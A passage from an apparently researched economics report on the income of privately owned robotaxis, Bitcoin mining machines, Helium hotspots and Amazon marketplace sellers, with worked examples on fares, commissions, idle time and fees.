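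Fares can rise above their pre-robotaxi level if a single supplier runs its cars on a separate app and human drivers can easily take up or leave the work. In the model, drivers stay only if their hourly earnings match what they could get elsewhere. Suppose they need $18 an hour, ignoring commission. If they have a passenger 60% of the time, the fare must be $30 per hour of carrying passengers. When robotaxis take some of the riders, the remaining drivers are farther apart and spend more time driving to pick-ups. If they now have a passenger only half the time, the fare must rise to $36. The single robotaxi supplier can charge that fare too, although its costs are much lower.

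Sharing one app avoids this, because drivers and robotaxis can then serve riders as a single fleet. Fares on a shared app are always lower than they were before robotaxis, and lower still when the suppliers compete.

Thousands of private owners on one shared app would come close to this last case, which is best for riders and worst for anyone hoping to earn more than an ordinary return. The large profits go to a supplier that can limit the number of cars, as a maker can but a private owner can't.

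*Evolution of Ride Services* studies competition between a ride-hailing platform and a company that runs its own robotaxis through a separate app. It finds that in many larger markets the platform ends up with more riders, higher profits and higher prices than the company, even when the platform's costs are higher.

Platforms that use robotaxis are likely to need human drivers for years. Uber has 8.8 million drivers and couriers, according to UCLA Anderson Review's account of research by Castro, Gao and Martin. In *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms*, Freund, Lobel and Zhao (2026) analyse the problem that relying on human drivers creates for whoever owns the robotaxis. Drivers leave if they don't get enough work, so the platform has to give them trips that robotaxis could have served.

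Suppose a city needs 1,000 cars at rush hour and 300 at midday, and has 300 robotaxis. If the robotaxis served every midday rider, the 700 human drivers needed at rush hour would have no midday work, and many might quit. To keep them, the platform gives them some midday trips and leaves some robotaxis parked.

Freund and colleagues compare four arrangements. On an open platform, a robotaxi supplier and human drivers both provide their own cars. In the other three, the supplier runs a service without human drivers, the platform leases the robotaxis, or a single company owns everything. Every arrangement except the service without human drivers risks leaving robotaxis underused. On an open platform, the supplier expects this and provides fewer cars, and the result can be far worse than with a single company.

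They find that the platform can recover much of this loss by promising in advance how much it will use the cars. With these promises, an open platform can work better than leasing or a service without drivers. For the investment owner in Li and Zardini's example city, at the 25% take rate, a promise of about five and a half paid hours a day would cover the full cost of the car. Without a promise, losing one paid hour a day to human drivers would cost the owner about three times the day's profit.

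## Waymo, Uber and Lyft: who owns the robotaxis already in service

Companies own nearly all the robotaxis that carry paying passengers today. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs the leading American service and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to The Next Web's *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026). Uber and Lyft have mostly added other firms' cars to their apps, though both plan to buy robotaxis. A private owner would have to compete with these fleets for passengers, with much less power than they do to negotiate terms.

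### Who buys the car and who pays when it is idle

The table compares the main arrangements in use or planned in late 2026.

| Arrangement | Who buys the car | Who sets the fare | Who finds the rider | Who bears idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own app | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo |
| Waymo's cars on Uber in Austin and Atlanta | Waymo | Uber, in line with its ordinary rides | Uber | Waymo, and Uber to an undisclosed extent |
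| Lucid and Rivian robotaxis on Uber | Uber, perhaps later with outside investors | Uber | Uber | Whoever owns the car |
| Tensor's cars on Lyft, planned for 2027 | Private buyers, and Lyft for its own fleet | Not announced | Lyft | Whoever owns the car |

When a passenger books through Waymo's own app, Waymo receives the whole fare and bears all the costs. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi*, a research note on private companies, estimates that such operators keep roughly 60% of their revenue after the direct costs of the rides, but must finance cars that cost $50,000 to $175,000. At that margin, a $100,000 car making 20 trips a day at $20 each would earn back its price in about 14 months, not counting what Waymo spent on developing the software. Waymo also pays for miles that earn nothing. Sherwood News cites an analysis of Californian regulatory data that found Waymo's cars drive roughly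 30% of their miles while waiting between trips, though their idle time has declined.

In Austin and Atlanta, passengers can get a Waymo only through Uber. Waymo provides the cars and the driving software, while Uber finds the riders and hires a contractor to clean, charge and maintain the cars. Quartz's *Uber and Waymo bring robotaxis to another U.S. city* reports that fares match those of UberX and Uber Comfort. The companies share revenue and costs but have not disclosed the split.

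Uber says this arrangement keeps the cars busier. Human drivers take the extra passengers at rush hour, so the robotaxi fleet can be small enough to stay busy for the rest of the day. In Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026), Uber reports that Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta make 30% more trips a day than cars on robotaxi-only platforms. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the number of daily trips per robotaxi on Uber is often in the mid-20s to low 30s. These are Uber's own figures, and Uber decides which car gets each trip. It could keep a few dozen robotaxis busy by giving them trips its human drivers would otherwise get, but that would be much harder with tens of thousands of robotaxis.

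Waymo is reducing its reliance on Uber, even though its cars on the platform have been busy. By June 2026 the companies had ended their arrangement in Phoenix, which Uber said had involved just over a dozen vehicles (Insurance Journal's *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix* (2026)). Waymo has also told Uber that it will offer rides through its own app in Austin and Atlanta from January 2028, although its current fleet there will stay on Uber until at least May 2028, according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. Uber had complaints too, including what it called unsustainable economics. In May 2026 dozens of empty Waymos circled a cul-de-sac in Atlanta, and Waymo blamed Uber's routing.

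Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, has called the company's deal with Waymo a "situationship". The Next Web reports that Risher acknowledged Waymo is in the stronger position because it controls the cars, the software and, increasingly, the relationship with riders. Waymo can threaten to leave a platform because it can find passengers without one, but a Cybercab owner can't because they are tied to Tesla's software and network.

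Uber is buying robotaxis, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. It says it will buy 20,000 Lucid cars over six years and pay Nuro, which makes the driving software, a per-mile licence fee (Axios' *Cash cab* (2025)). It has also ordered 10,000 robotaxis from the carmaker Rivian, with an option on 40,000 more, for use from 2028, according to Smart Cities Dive. Rivian agreed not to sell fully autonomous vehicles to Uber's direct rivals for a set period, Fortune (2026) reports. A large buyer can thus impose limits on a carmaker, unlike Tesla's buyers, who must accept limits that Tesla sets.

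Nuro's fee is also better for the owner than Tesla's subscription. Uber pays Nuro less when a car has less work, so Nuro shares the cost of idle time. Tesla charges $299 a month however much the car drives, which is 13 cents a mile for a Cybercab that drives 27,000 miles a year and 27 cents if it drives half as far.

Uber doesn't intend to own all these cars forever. It expects to commit more than $10 billion to robotaxis over the coming years and is looking for outside investors, according to Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026). On Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Khosrowshahi compared the future owners to real-estate investment trusts, which own hotels and pay the income to their shareholders. He also hoped that within ten years every new car would be able to drive itself and join a network like Uber's. If families can add their spare cars, they will compete with the investors'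 fleets, and Li and Zardini's model suggests they could drive the investors out.

Waymo also uses outside fleet firms. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo was preparing to launch in Miami with Moove, which manages fleets of electric vehicles, and in Dallas with the car-rental company Avis Budget. Such firms can earn a fee for looking after the cars without risking money on resale value, unless they also finance the cars.

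The plan closest to what Musk promised Tesla owners comes from Lyft and Tensor, a Californian company developing a self-driving luxury car for private buyers. Owners would be able to use their Tensors for Lyft rides as soon as they received them. In its announcement, Lyft (2025) said it aimed to launch in a first city in 2027 and that Flexdrive, its fleet-management subsidiary, could eventually clean, charge and maintain owners' cars. It described the cars as assets that could earn income "around the clock", but gave no commission, fare or minimum payment. Lyft has also reserved hundreds of Tensors for its own fleets, so private owners may have to compete with the platform from the start. Because Lyft doesn't make the car, owners might be able to move it to another platform, which would be an advantage over owning a Cybercab.

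### Who paid when Waymo lost the freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol cars, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and it said the new ban would last until Waymo showed it had fixed the problem. This was Waymo's second freeway stoppage in the state that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

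California's order applied only in that state, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in every area that had them. These were the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars kept driving on city streets.

Waymo owns the cars and wrote the software, so it bore most of the financial loss from its own mistake. It lost some longer trips, and others kept its cars busy for longer because they had to use slower roads. In Austin, Uber could send a human driver to anyone who needed the freeway and still collect a commission. Passengers who wanted a driverless car had a slower trip.

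A private owner would have lost money because of someone else's mistake. If freeway trips bring in a fifth of the fares for the car in the first section's example, a six-month freeway ban would reduce the owner's payouts by $2,700 and electricity costs by about $135. The year's profit would fall by nearly half, from $5,441 to about $2,880. The platform would lose $900 in commission, but if it also supplies the software, as Tesla does, it would still collect the full subscription. A one-month ban from all roads would cost the owner about $1,800.

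The owner would also have no say in a voluntary pause like the one Waymo extended to Florida, Texas and Arizona. A company that has sold its cars loses less by stopping them, so it may stop them sooner when there is danger, which is good for public safety. But it also has less reason to fix the problem quickly. Owners could protect themselves with a contract that suspends the subscription and pays them for lost time whenever faulty software keeps their cars from working.

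### Robotaxi fares and human-driven fares

Obi, an app that compares ride prices, ran the latest large fare comparison, simulating more than 94,000 ride requests in the San Francisco Bay Area between 27 November 2025 and 1 January 2026. The averages below come from Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber* and the medians from TaxiPoint.

| | Average fare | Median fare |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | $17.25 |
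| Uber | $17.47 | $14.94 |
| Lyft | $15.47 | $12.99 |
| Tesla | Not given | $7.39 |

Waymo's average price was about 13% above Uber's and 27% above Lyft's. When Waymo first entered the market, it typically charged 30% to 40% more than ordinary ride-hailing, so some passengers have been willing to pay extra for a car without a driver. Waymo also had no drivers to pay, and it did not pass that saving on to passengers.

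Tesla charged less than half as much as Waymo. Its Bay Area cars still had a human safety driver (Obi, 2026), so the low fare did not come from saving on wages. According to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026), Tesla was probably subsidising rides to attract customers, as Uber and Lyft once did, though its cars may also be cheaper to run because they have fewer sensors.

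A private owner of the car in the first section would need between four and five trips a day at Waymo's median fare to cover the car's costs, including a 5% return on its price, after paying a 25% commission. At Tesla's median fare, the owner would need nearly eleven. Both figures assume that every trip costs the owner the same as the five-mile trip in that section. A Cybercab owner on Tesla's network would probably have to accept Tesla's fares, even if Tesla kept them low to win passengers from Waymo. Tesla could treat the loss from low fares as an investment in a network it will own for years, but the owner's car might wear out in four or five years.

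Company fleets can also spread their costs over more trips if they keep their cars as busy as Uber says. The subscription, insurance, registration and forgone interest on the car in the first section come to $2.28 a trip at ten trips a day and 91 cents at 25. These costs would be $1.37 a trip higher for an owner whose car makes ten trips a day than for a fleet whose cars make 25.

These prices are almost a year old, and fares appear to have changed since. Uber told investors in August 2026 that Los Angeles and San Francisco were among the American markets where its prices had fallen most. Waymo competes with Uber in both cities, but Uber attributes its growth there to lower insurance costs, which it passed on to passengers. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) warned in August that a ride with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, could cost more than an Uber.

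Human drivers already use their own cars to compete with company-owned robotaxis. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites Gridwise data showing that drivers in Los Angeles, where Waymo has its own app, have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. In Austin, where Waymo's cars are on Uber, Khosrowshahi said in late 2025 that drivers' hourly earnings had outpaced those in the rest of the country. He added that it was too early to know whether robotaxis had anything to do with the growth of such markets. Austin then had far fewer Waymos than a mature market would, so its drivers' earnings are weak evidence of how private owners would fare against a large fleet.

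### Would a maker sell a profitable robotaxi?

Lambert responded to Tesla's search for businesses to buy Cybercab fleets by arguing that nobody should want one. Tesla builds the car, owns the network, and sets the fares and how they are split. If a Cybercab really earned $30,000 a year, Lambert sees no reason for Tesla to give that money to a stranger, writing, "Companies don't outsource money machines. They outsource risk." In Lambert's view, the buyer pays for the car and bears its depreciation, while Tesla keeps the profit on the software and a cut of every fare.

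This argument underestimates what Tesla would earn from a car after selling it. Suppose a Cybercab will bring in $50,000 over its life after running costs, in today's money, whoever owns it. If Tesla sells the car and later collects $20,000 of that in commission and subscriptions, the buyer gets the other $30,000. Tesla can charge $30,000 for the car and be as well off as if it had kept it. So a maker can sell a profitable car without losing money by doing so, but at that price the buyer earns only an ordinary return.

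Tesla and the buyer can both gain from a sale only if the buyer has some advantage over Tesla, such as cheaper financing or lower upkeep costs. Otherwise, the buyer may just be more optimistic than Tesla. That should worry the buyer, because Tesla has records of what its cars earn.

The most common reply to Lambert is that no maker can afford to own every car. *Tesla Robotaxi*, published in the newsletter Platform Aeronaut in 2024 before Tesla unveiled the Cybercab, estimated that building a fleet of three million robotaxis over ten years would cost about $100 billion. Assuming an $8 fare and 19 trips a day, it calculated that Tesla would clear $2.42 a ride after paying for the cars if it owned them. If Tesla instead sold them to Uber or Lyft and charged a quarter of each fare for the driving software, it would receive $2.00 a ride, nearly all of it profit.

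On those figures, Tesla earns $2,900 a year more by keeping a car than by selling it, but keeping it ties up about $25,000. If Tesla could afford to own only one car, it would clear about $16,800 a year by keeping it. If it sold that car and used the money to build and sell another, it would receive about $13,900 a year from each, or about $27,800 in total. A maker short of money can therefore earn more by selling profitable cars than by keeping them. The same newsletter calls the arrangement "kind of a poor business model for the fleet owner", which fits this example.

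Tesla probably isn't short of money now. Its factory can build up to 125,000 Cybercabs a year, according to Axios' *Entrepreneurs could hold the key to Tesla's Cybercab plans*. Even at the full retail price, a year's output would be worth about $3.75 billion, and Lambert says Tesla has the cash to run the cars itself. Tesla told shareholders that batteries were the main near-term limit on increasing its vehicle production. As long as that's true, every Cybercab it sells is one fewer for its own fleet, so selling doesn't help the network grow faster. That would change if Tesla came anywhere near Musk's goal of three million cars a year, worth $90 billion at today's price.

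Waymo and Uber fit the capital explanation better. Waymo has a rich parent company and keeps its cars. Uber generated $10.1 billion of free cash flow in the year to June 2026, but it had a large acquisition to pay for and is seeking outside money for robotaxis.

Franchising offers decades of evidence on a similar choice. A restaurant chain can own an outlet or let an independent owner run it under the chain's name in return for fees. The economist Paul Rubin argued in 1978 that chains franchise because an owner works harder than a salaried manager. He thought a need for capital was a weak explanation. Someone with all their savings in one restaurant takes more risk than an investor with a small share of every restaurant, and should demand a higher return, so a chain that only wanted money could raise it more cheaply by selling shares in the whole business.

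Later studies mostly support Rubin. James Brickley and Frederick Dark found in 1987 that chains tend to franchise outlets that are hard to watch because they are far from supervisors. Francine Lafontaine and Kathryn Shaw found in 2005 that chains with valuable brands own more of their outlets, probably because a careless franchisee could do those brands more damage. Franchisees can also do well. Patrick Kaufmann and Lafontaine estimated in 1994 that McDonald's left its franchisees with more than an ordinary return. It wanted owners who would work full-time in the restaurant, and few such people could afford to pay the full value of the business.

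McDonald's is a counterexample to the claim that a company would never sell a money machine. But McDonald's shares its profits so that franchisees will work hard, and the owner of a single Cybercab has little work to do because Tesla supplies the driving, routine maintenance and remote help. A business that kept a hundred cars clean and charged in a distant city would be more like a franchisee. Axios compares such businesses to the more than 4,000 independent firms that deliver parcels for Amazon with their own drivers. Amazon says the vast majority of these firms are profitable, though one group of them recently organised to seek better terms.

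A maker can pay for local upkeep without selling the cars. Waymo keeps ownership of its cars, and Landymore (2026) reports in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that some former Lyft drivers now clean and service them. Selling makes sense only if an owner with money at stake would look after the cars better or more cheaply than a contractor.

Selling cars only partly shares the risk of a new business. Tesla's commission does share it, because Tesla earns less when fares fall, but the purchase price and monthly subscription leave the owner with the risk. Tesla could share more of it by charging by the mile, as Nuro does, or by promising to buy the cars back.

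### How to tell why a maker is selling

An outsider can't see Tesla's forecasts, but its terms and choice of buyers would provide clues.

| If Tesla sells because | An observer would expect it to |
|---|---|
| it expects the cars to earn less than their price | refuse buy-backs and guaranteed income, keep its own cars' earnings secret, and sell more as fares fall |
| it lacks capital | borrow and seek large investors too, and sell fewer cars when it has plenty of cash |
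| it wants local upkeep | choose buyers with depots and staff, mostly in cities where it has none |
| it wants to share the risk | charge mainly by commission or by the mile, and accept some of the depreciation |

The most useful check would be to compare Tesla's own cars with customers' cars in the same city. If Tesla published both groups' trips, fares and idle hours, buyers could see whether it kept the best work for its own cars, and whether it was selling cars in its best areas or only in those it wanted to leave.

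The evidence so far doesn't fit Lambert's explanation very well. Tesla is keeping most Cybercabs for its own fleet, whereas a company that thought the cars were bad investments would try to sell them. But Tesla has also sold its first Cybercabs without letting buyers earn money from them, which does nothing to relieve a shortage of robotaxis on its network. Tesla describes these sales as a small pilot, which is plausible for now. Lambert's warning will be much harder to dismiss if Tesla begins selling most of its output just as fares are falling and still offers no buy-back.

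## Bitcoin mining machines and Helium hotspots: income when anyone can add a machine

Lambert's question, why a maker would sell a machine that earns money, had already come up with machines that mine Bitcoin, a digital currency. The head of the blockchain company Sia warned buyers to ask why makers were selling them "money printing machines", as Arnosti and Weinberg (2022) recount in *Bitcoin*. No company runs the Bitcoin network or takes a commission on what miners earn, so mining is a good test of how letting anyone add a machine, by itself, affects owners' income. Owners of Helium hotspots, small radio devices that people installed at home to earn digital tokens, were in a worse position than miners because hardly anyone paid to use the devices.

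### How miners share a fixed reward

Miners maintain Bitcoin's record of payments. Their machines guess at the solution to a puzzle, and the first miner to find it adds a batch of payments, called a block, to the record and receives newly created coins plus fees. Bitcoin's software changes the difficulty of the puzzle about every two weeks so that miners find a block every ten minutes on average, however many machines they run. The number of new coins per block halves about every four years and is now 3.125, or about 450 coins a day for all miners together.

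One machine would hardly ever find a block, so miners join pools that divide the winnings according to each member's computing power. On average, a machine earns:

income = value of all rewards × machine's computing power ÷ computing power of all machines

Pools charge a fee, but members can switch pools. The bigger problem for an owner is the last term in the formula. A new machine doesn't create extra coins, so everything it earns comes out of other machines' income. On 27 November 2026, difficulty rose by 7.61%, which cut the earnings of each unit of computing power by 7.08%, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

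The table compares what happens to two Bitmain machines if the network's computing power doubles while Bitcoin's price stays the same. The machines' specifications and the electricity price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour come from *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026). The starting income is $55 a day per petahash per second (a unit of computing power), which was roughly the average in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Bitcoin Mining Q3 Look-Back and 2026 Outlook* (TheEnergyMag, 2025).

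| Per day | Newer machine (S21 XP) | Older machine (S19K Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Income before | $14.85 | $6.60 |
| Electricity | −$4.37 | −$3.31 |
| **Left before** | **$10.48** | **$3.29** |
| Income after the network doubles | $7.42 | $3.30 |
| Electricity | −$4.37 | −$3.31 |
| **Left after** | **$3.05** | **−$0.01** |

The newer machine's income halves, but its income after electricity costs falls by 71%. The older machine no longer earns enough to pay for its electricity. If the added machines use as much power as the existing ones, miners as a group pay twice as much for electricity to mine the same number of coins.

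### When people buy mining machines

Prat and Walter (2018), in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, use Bitcoin's price to predict how much computing power miners will install. When the price rises, each machine earns more, until a new machine becomes worth buying. People then add machines, and income per machine stops rising. When the price falls, people stop buying, but existing owners keep their machines running because the machines have no other use. Nothing in the model limits how far these owners' income can fall.

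The income needed to attract buyers also falls over time, because new machines get cheaper and use less electricity. Prat and Walter's estimates imply that the cost of a given amount of computing power fell by about 69% a year between April 2011 and January 2013, and by about 53% a year between October 2014 and March 2017. In their model, people in the later period bought machines only when a year's income at the current rate would slightly exceed the machine's lifetime cost, including electricity, because that income would soon shrink.

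The model fits the data well given how simple it is. Prat and Walter adjusted only two numbers to match 608 days of data in the first period and 913 in the second. Each simulation started from the network's actual computing power and stayed close to the real path over the long run without further correction. When they fitted the model to only the early part of the second period, it also predicted the rest accurately. The same test revealed little about the first period, because miners added machines only at its beginning and end.

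The model did worse around July 2016, when the reward halved, because it assumes miners don't expect halvings. It also overestimated how quickly miners could respond when Bitcoin's price jumped by 30% or more in a day, because buyers had to wait for machines to be built and delivered. Existing owners earned unusually high incomes during these waits. Prat and Walter left out the 20 months between the two periods, when miners switched to chips designed only for mining and the technology improved much faster than the model assumes, which would have been especially hard on owners of older equipment.

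The network has kept growing since then, from about 10 exahashes per second in July 2017, by Prat and Walter's figures, to more than 1,100 by late 2025, which is nearly seven doublings. The best machine of July 2017, which cost $2,400, would have earned less than 1% as many coins a day by late 2025 as when it was new, partly because the reward per block had also halved twice.

Prat and Walter (2021) find that miners invested a significant share of their rewards in equipment and made only a limited gain from creating new coins. Much of the money therefore went to the firms that made the machines.

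### How makers take part of the gain

Buyers will pay more for a machine when they expect it to earn more, so a maker can charge more when mining is profitable. *Correct Cryptocurrency ASIC Pricing* (Yaish and Zohar, 2020) describes what it calls anecdotal evidence that the market usually prices machines on their expected returns. It also notes that makers with a backlog often charge extra for early delivery. That premium lets a maker collect part of the high early income before the owner has mined anything.

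Yaish and Zohar argue that buyers can overpay for a mining machine if they price it on its expected return. In their example, a coin costs $400 today and is equally likely to be worth $800 or $200 tomorrow. A machine can mine one coin tomorrow using $250 of electricity. Its owner makes $550 if the coin's price rises and switches the machine off if it falls, so the expected income is $275.

A buyer could get the same payoff without a machine. Ignoring interest, they could put up $183.33, borrow the same amount and buy eleven twelfths of a coin. After repaying the loan, they would have $550 if the price rose and nothing if it fell. The machine is therefore worth $183.33, and anyone who pays $275 for it gives the seller an extra $91.67. Using historical data, Yaish and Zohar found that a mix of coins and bonds designed to imitate a mining machine had earned significantly more than the machine.

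Competition between makers limits how much they can charge. If the best maker can produce a unit of computing power for $10 and its closest rival can do it for $14, the best maker can charge just under $14 and keep nearly $4. If it charged more, miners would buy from the rival. Arnosti and Weinberg use this competition to explain why a company would sell a machine that prints money. In their model, the maker with the best machine sells it to the whole market, even if it has cheap electricity and mines for itself, because those customers would otherwise buy from a rival. Tesla faces less of this pressure, because a rival's car can't earn money on Tesla's network.

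Bitmain sold mining machines and also mined bitcoin itself. According to a 2018 prospectus that Arnosti and Weinberg cite, miners used its machines for about 75% of all mining. It also earned $53 million from its own mining in 2016 and $199 million in 2017, or 9.6% and 6.2% of the world total. In 2017 people discovered a hidden feature that allowed Bitmain to shut down machines it had sold, much as Tesla can disable a Cybercab remotely.

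Bitdeer, another maker, has almost stopped selling machines to outsiders. According to Bitdeer (2026), its sales of machines and accessories fell from $69.5 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $0.4 million a year later, while the computing power it used for its own mining grew almost fivefold. Bitdeer may have kept its machines partly because buyers would no longer pay enough for them. Its own mining brought in $168.4 million in the second quarter of 2026 but made a gross loss of $2.7 million. Electricity cost $84.7 million, and depreciation and some staff share awards cost another $79.8 million. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026) reports that the company mined more coins and made a gross profit in the third quarter, but its net loss widened to $125.5 million.

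### Miners' margins in 2025 and 2026

Mining income fell from about $55 per petahash per second in the third quarter of 2025 to below $35 that November. TheEnergyMag put the median total cost for listed mining companies at about $44.80, so a typical company was losing money once it counted overheads and equipment. At that income, a new machine would take more than 1,200 days to pay for itself, and the mining reward would halve again before then.

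Income then fell below $32 in February 2026, a record low at the time, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Hashprice Hits Record Low as BTC Falls Below $70,000* (2026). It was about $33 at the start of November and reached a new low of $19.04 on 6 December. Belov calculates that at that level the newer machine in the table earns $5.14 a day, or 77 cents after electricity. That is about $280 a year, so even a $1,000 machine would take more than three years to pay for itself. The older machine loses about a dollar a day if its owner leaves it on.

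The newer machine covers its electricity cost only when power is priced at 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour or less. Households in most rich countries pay far more, so running one at home would usually lose money.

The latest fall in income must have come from Bitcoin's price, not from new entrants. *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026), by the fund manager VanEck, reported that the network's computing power was 13.2% below its November 2025 peak, as American mining companies turned to AI work. That decline gave each remaining machine about 15% more coins. The puzzle was also slightly easier in early December than at the start of November, when EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026) reported the higher income. But earlier entry had left owners with little margin to absorb the fall.

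Low-cost miners can still make money. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, a miner whose costs are 10% below the break-even level owns 10% of all computing power and keeps 10% of its income as profit. Cheap electricity and a good site can therefore be worth more than the machines. Bitdeer has leased part of its capacity in Norway for AI computing in a 16-year deal worth $4.7 billion. Someone who owned only mining machines would have had nothing comparable to lease out.

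### Helium's early and late owners

Amir Haleem co-founded Helium in 2013, and the company was losing money when it turned to cryptocurrency in 2017, according to Fortune (2022). Helium launched its network in 2019. People bought hotspots that provided wireless coverage for low-power devices, and Helium rewarded them with tokens called HNT.

Some of the first Helium hotspot owners did very well. A Forbes investigation found 30 digital wallets that appeared to belong to Helium employees, their friends and families, and investors. The wallets received 3.5 million tokens in the network's first three months, according to a thread by one of the reporters, reposted on Thread Reader. Fortune reports that this was half of all the tokens mined in that time. These tokens were worth $250 million at their peak and about $21 million after the market crashed in 2022, according to CryptoPotato. Contrary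 Research's *Nova Labs (Helium)* (2023) notes that other early owners could also earn attractive returns before 2021.

By September 2022 owners had spent more than $500 million on hotspots, and their rewards had fallen sharply. One owner told Forbes that she was lucky to make $5. Later buyers had to share the tokens with many more hotspots, and the token's price also fell, from a high of $50.77 to $2.20 a year later. Suppose a hotspot earned ten tokens a month at the peak price, worth $508. If the number of hotspots then doubled while the supply of new tokens stayed the same, it would earn five tokens a month, worth $254 at the peak price but only $11 at the lower one.

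Customers spent too little to make up for this. Forbes found that they had paid only about $92,000 to use the network in roughly a year. At that rate, even if owners had received all of the money, they would have needed more than 5,000 years to recover what they spent on hotspots. ByteTree's *Helium* (2024) puts genuine use at less than $2,000 a month between August and October 2022. Owners' income had come mainly from newly issued tokens, whose value depended on other people wanting to buy them.

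Critics accused the company of hiding how much insiders had received. According to Business2Community, Haleem replied that half of the hotspots had gone to employees and their families and friends, but he did not think the company should have disclosed their additional windfall. The company should have told later buyers who had earned the early rewards, because they needed to know this to judge whether they could expect anything similar. That is true even though the insiders took a risk by setting up hotspots before the token had proved its worth.

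### Where robotaxis and AI agents differ

Unlike extra mining machines, which don't produce more coins, extra robotaxis can provide more rides. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each make 20 trips a day at $10. Another 1,000 then arrive, the fare falls to $7 and passengers take 32,000 trips a day instead of 20,000. Total daily fares rise from $200,000 to $224,000, but each car's fares fall from $200 to $112. If mining machines earning $200 each doubled in number, each would earn $100. For each car to keep earning $200 at the $7 fare, passengers would have to take about 57,000 trips a day, nearly three times as many as before. The growth in demand therefore helps owners somewhat, but passengers get most of the benefit. The platform also gains, because a 25% commission rises from $50,000 to $56,000 a day.

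A robotaxi also competes only with other cars in its area, whereas a mining machine competes with every other one in the world. A city or a platform could cap the number of robotaxis, while nobody can turn new Bitcoin miners away. But a platform that sells the cars, as Tesla does, has little reason to set a cap.

Helium's experience is most relevant to new platforms. If a platform tops up owners' payouts to attract them, their early income will be a poor measure of what customers are willing to pay. Buyers would need to know how much of that income came from customers before relying on it.

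Like mining machines, many AI agents can sell their work anywhere in the world. Their early owners may have even less time to profit, because a developer can copy a successful agent almost immediately, while factories took time to build and deliver new mining machines. Demand for an agent's work can grow as its price falls, whereas adding mining machines doesn't increase Bitcoin's rewards. But an owner whose agent does the same work as thousands of others would need an advantage, such as loyal customers or data that rivals can't get, to earn more than the cost of running it.

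## Amazon: seller fees, rival products and the exclusion of outside AI agents

Unlike Bitcoin miners, sellers on Amazon's marketplace operate under terms set by one company. Independent sellers account for more than 60% of sales there. They buy stock, build listings and collect customer reviews before they know what Amazon will charge them next year. Amazon also sells its own products beside theirs and decides which offers shoppers see first. It can therefore raise fees or favor its own products after sellers have invested, a problem known as hold-up. Two decades of fees, lawsuits and research show how far Amazon has used this position.

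### What sellers pay, and what they pay it for

Most sellers pay a referral fee, a commission of about 15%. They can also pay for Fulfillment by Amazon, a service that stores, packs and delivers their goods, and for advertising, which puts a product near the top of search results.

Estimates of total seller fees come mostly from Amazon's critics and from market researchers. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), which published *Amazon's Monopoly Tollbooth in 2023* (2023), campaigns against concentrated corporate power. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened its antitrust case against Amazon with its *Complaint* (2023). Fortune (2024) reports figures from the research firm Marketplace Pulse.

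| Estimate | Sellers covered | Earlier share of sales | Later share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILSR, all fees | Independent US sellers | 19% in 2014 | 45% in early 2023 |
| FTC, all fees | Those who use Amazon's fulfilment | 27.6% in 2014 | Nearly half by 2023 |
| Marketplace Pulse, all fees | Small and midsize sellers | About 40% in 2017 | About 50% in 2022 |
| ILSR, referral and advertising only | Independent US sellers | 15% in about 2017 | 22% in 2023 |

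Part of the rise in ILSR's total may come from more sellers buying fulfilment, which would raise the average even if no fee had changed. That can't explain the FTC's figures, which cover only sellers who already used the service.

The total still overstates what Amazon charges for access to its shoppers, because it includes fulfilment, and the seller would have to store and post the item anyway. On a $30 item, ILSR's averages imply a referral fee of $4.50, advertising of $2.10 and fulfilment of $6.90, which leaves the seller $16.50. Amazon says its fulfilment costs 30% less on average than standard shipping from other large logistics firms. If that holds here, the seller would pay one of those firms about $9.90.

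Referral and advertising fees are a better measure of the price of access. On a $30 sale they rose from $4.50 to $6.60, far less than the total did, but the increase reduces the seller's margin by the same amount. If the goods and overheads cost $14, the seller makes $2.50 a unit, compared with $4.60 without the advertising.

Part of the fulfilment fee should also count as a price for access to shoppers. The FTC says Amazon requires sellers to use its fulfilment service for their goods to qualify for Prime, the subscription that gives shoppers fast free delivery. Amazon replies that fulfilment and advertising are optional, and that sellers can use the Prime badge with other logistics firms that deliver fast enough. According to ILSR, Amazon closed that option in 2019 and later reopened it with fees that discourage its use. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Fees Only Go Up* reports that more than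 90% of top sellers use Amazon's service, and argues that Amazon has made it a requirement in practice. Nobody can say exactly how much of the $6.90 pays for delivery and how much pays for visibility to Prime members.

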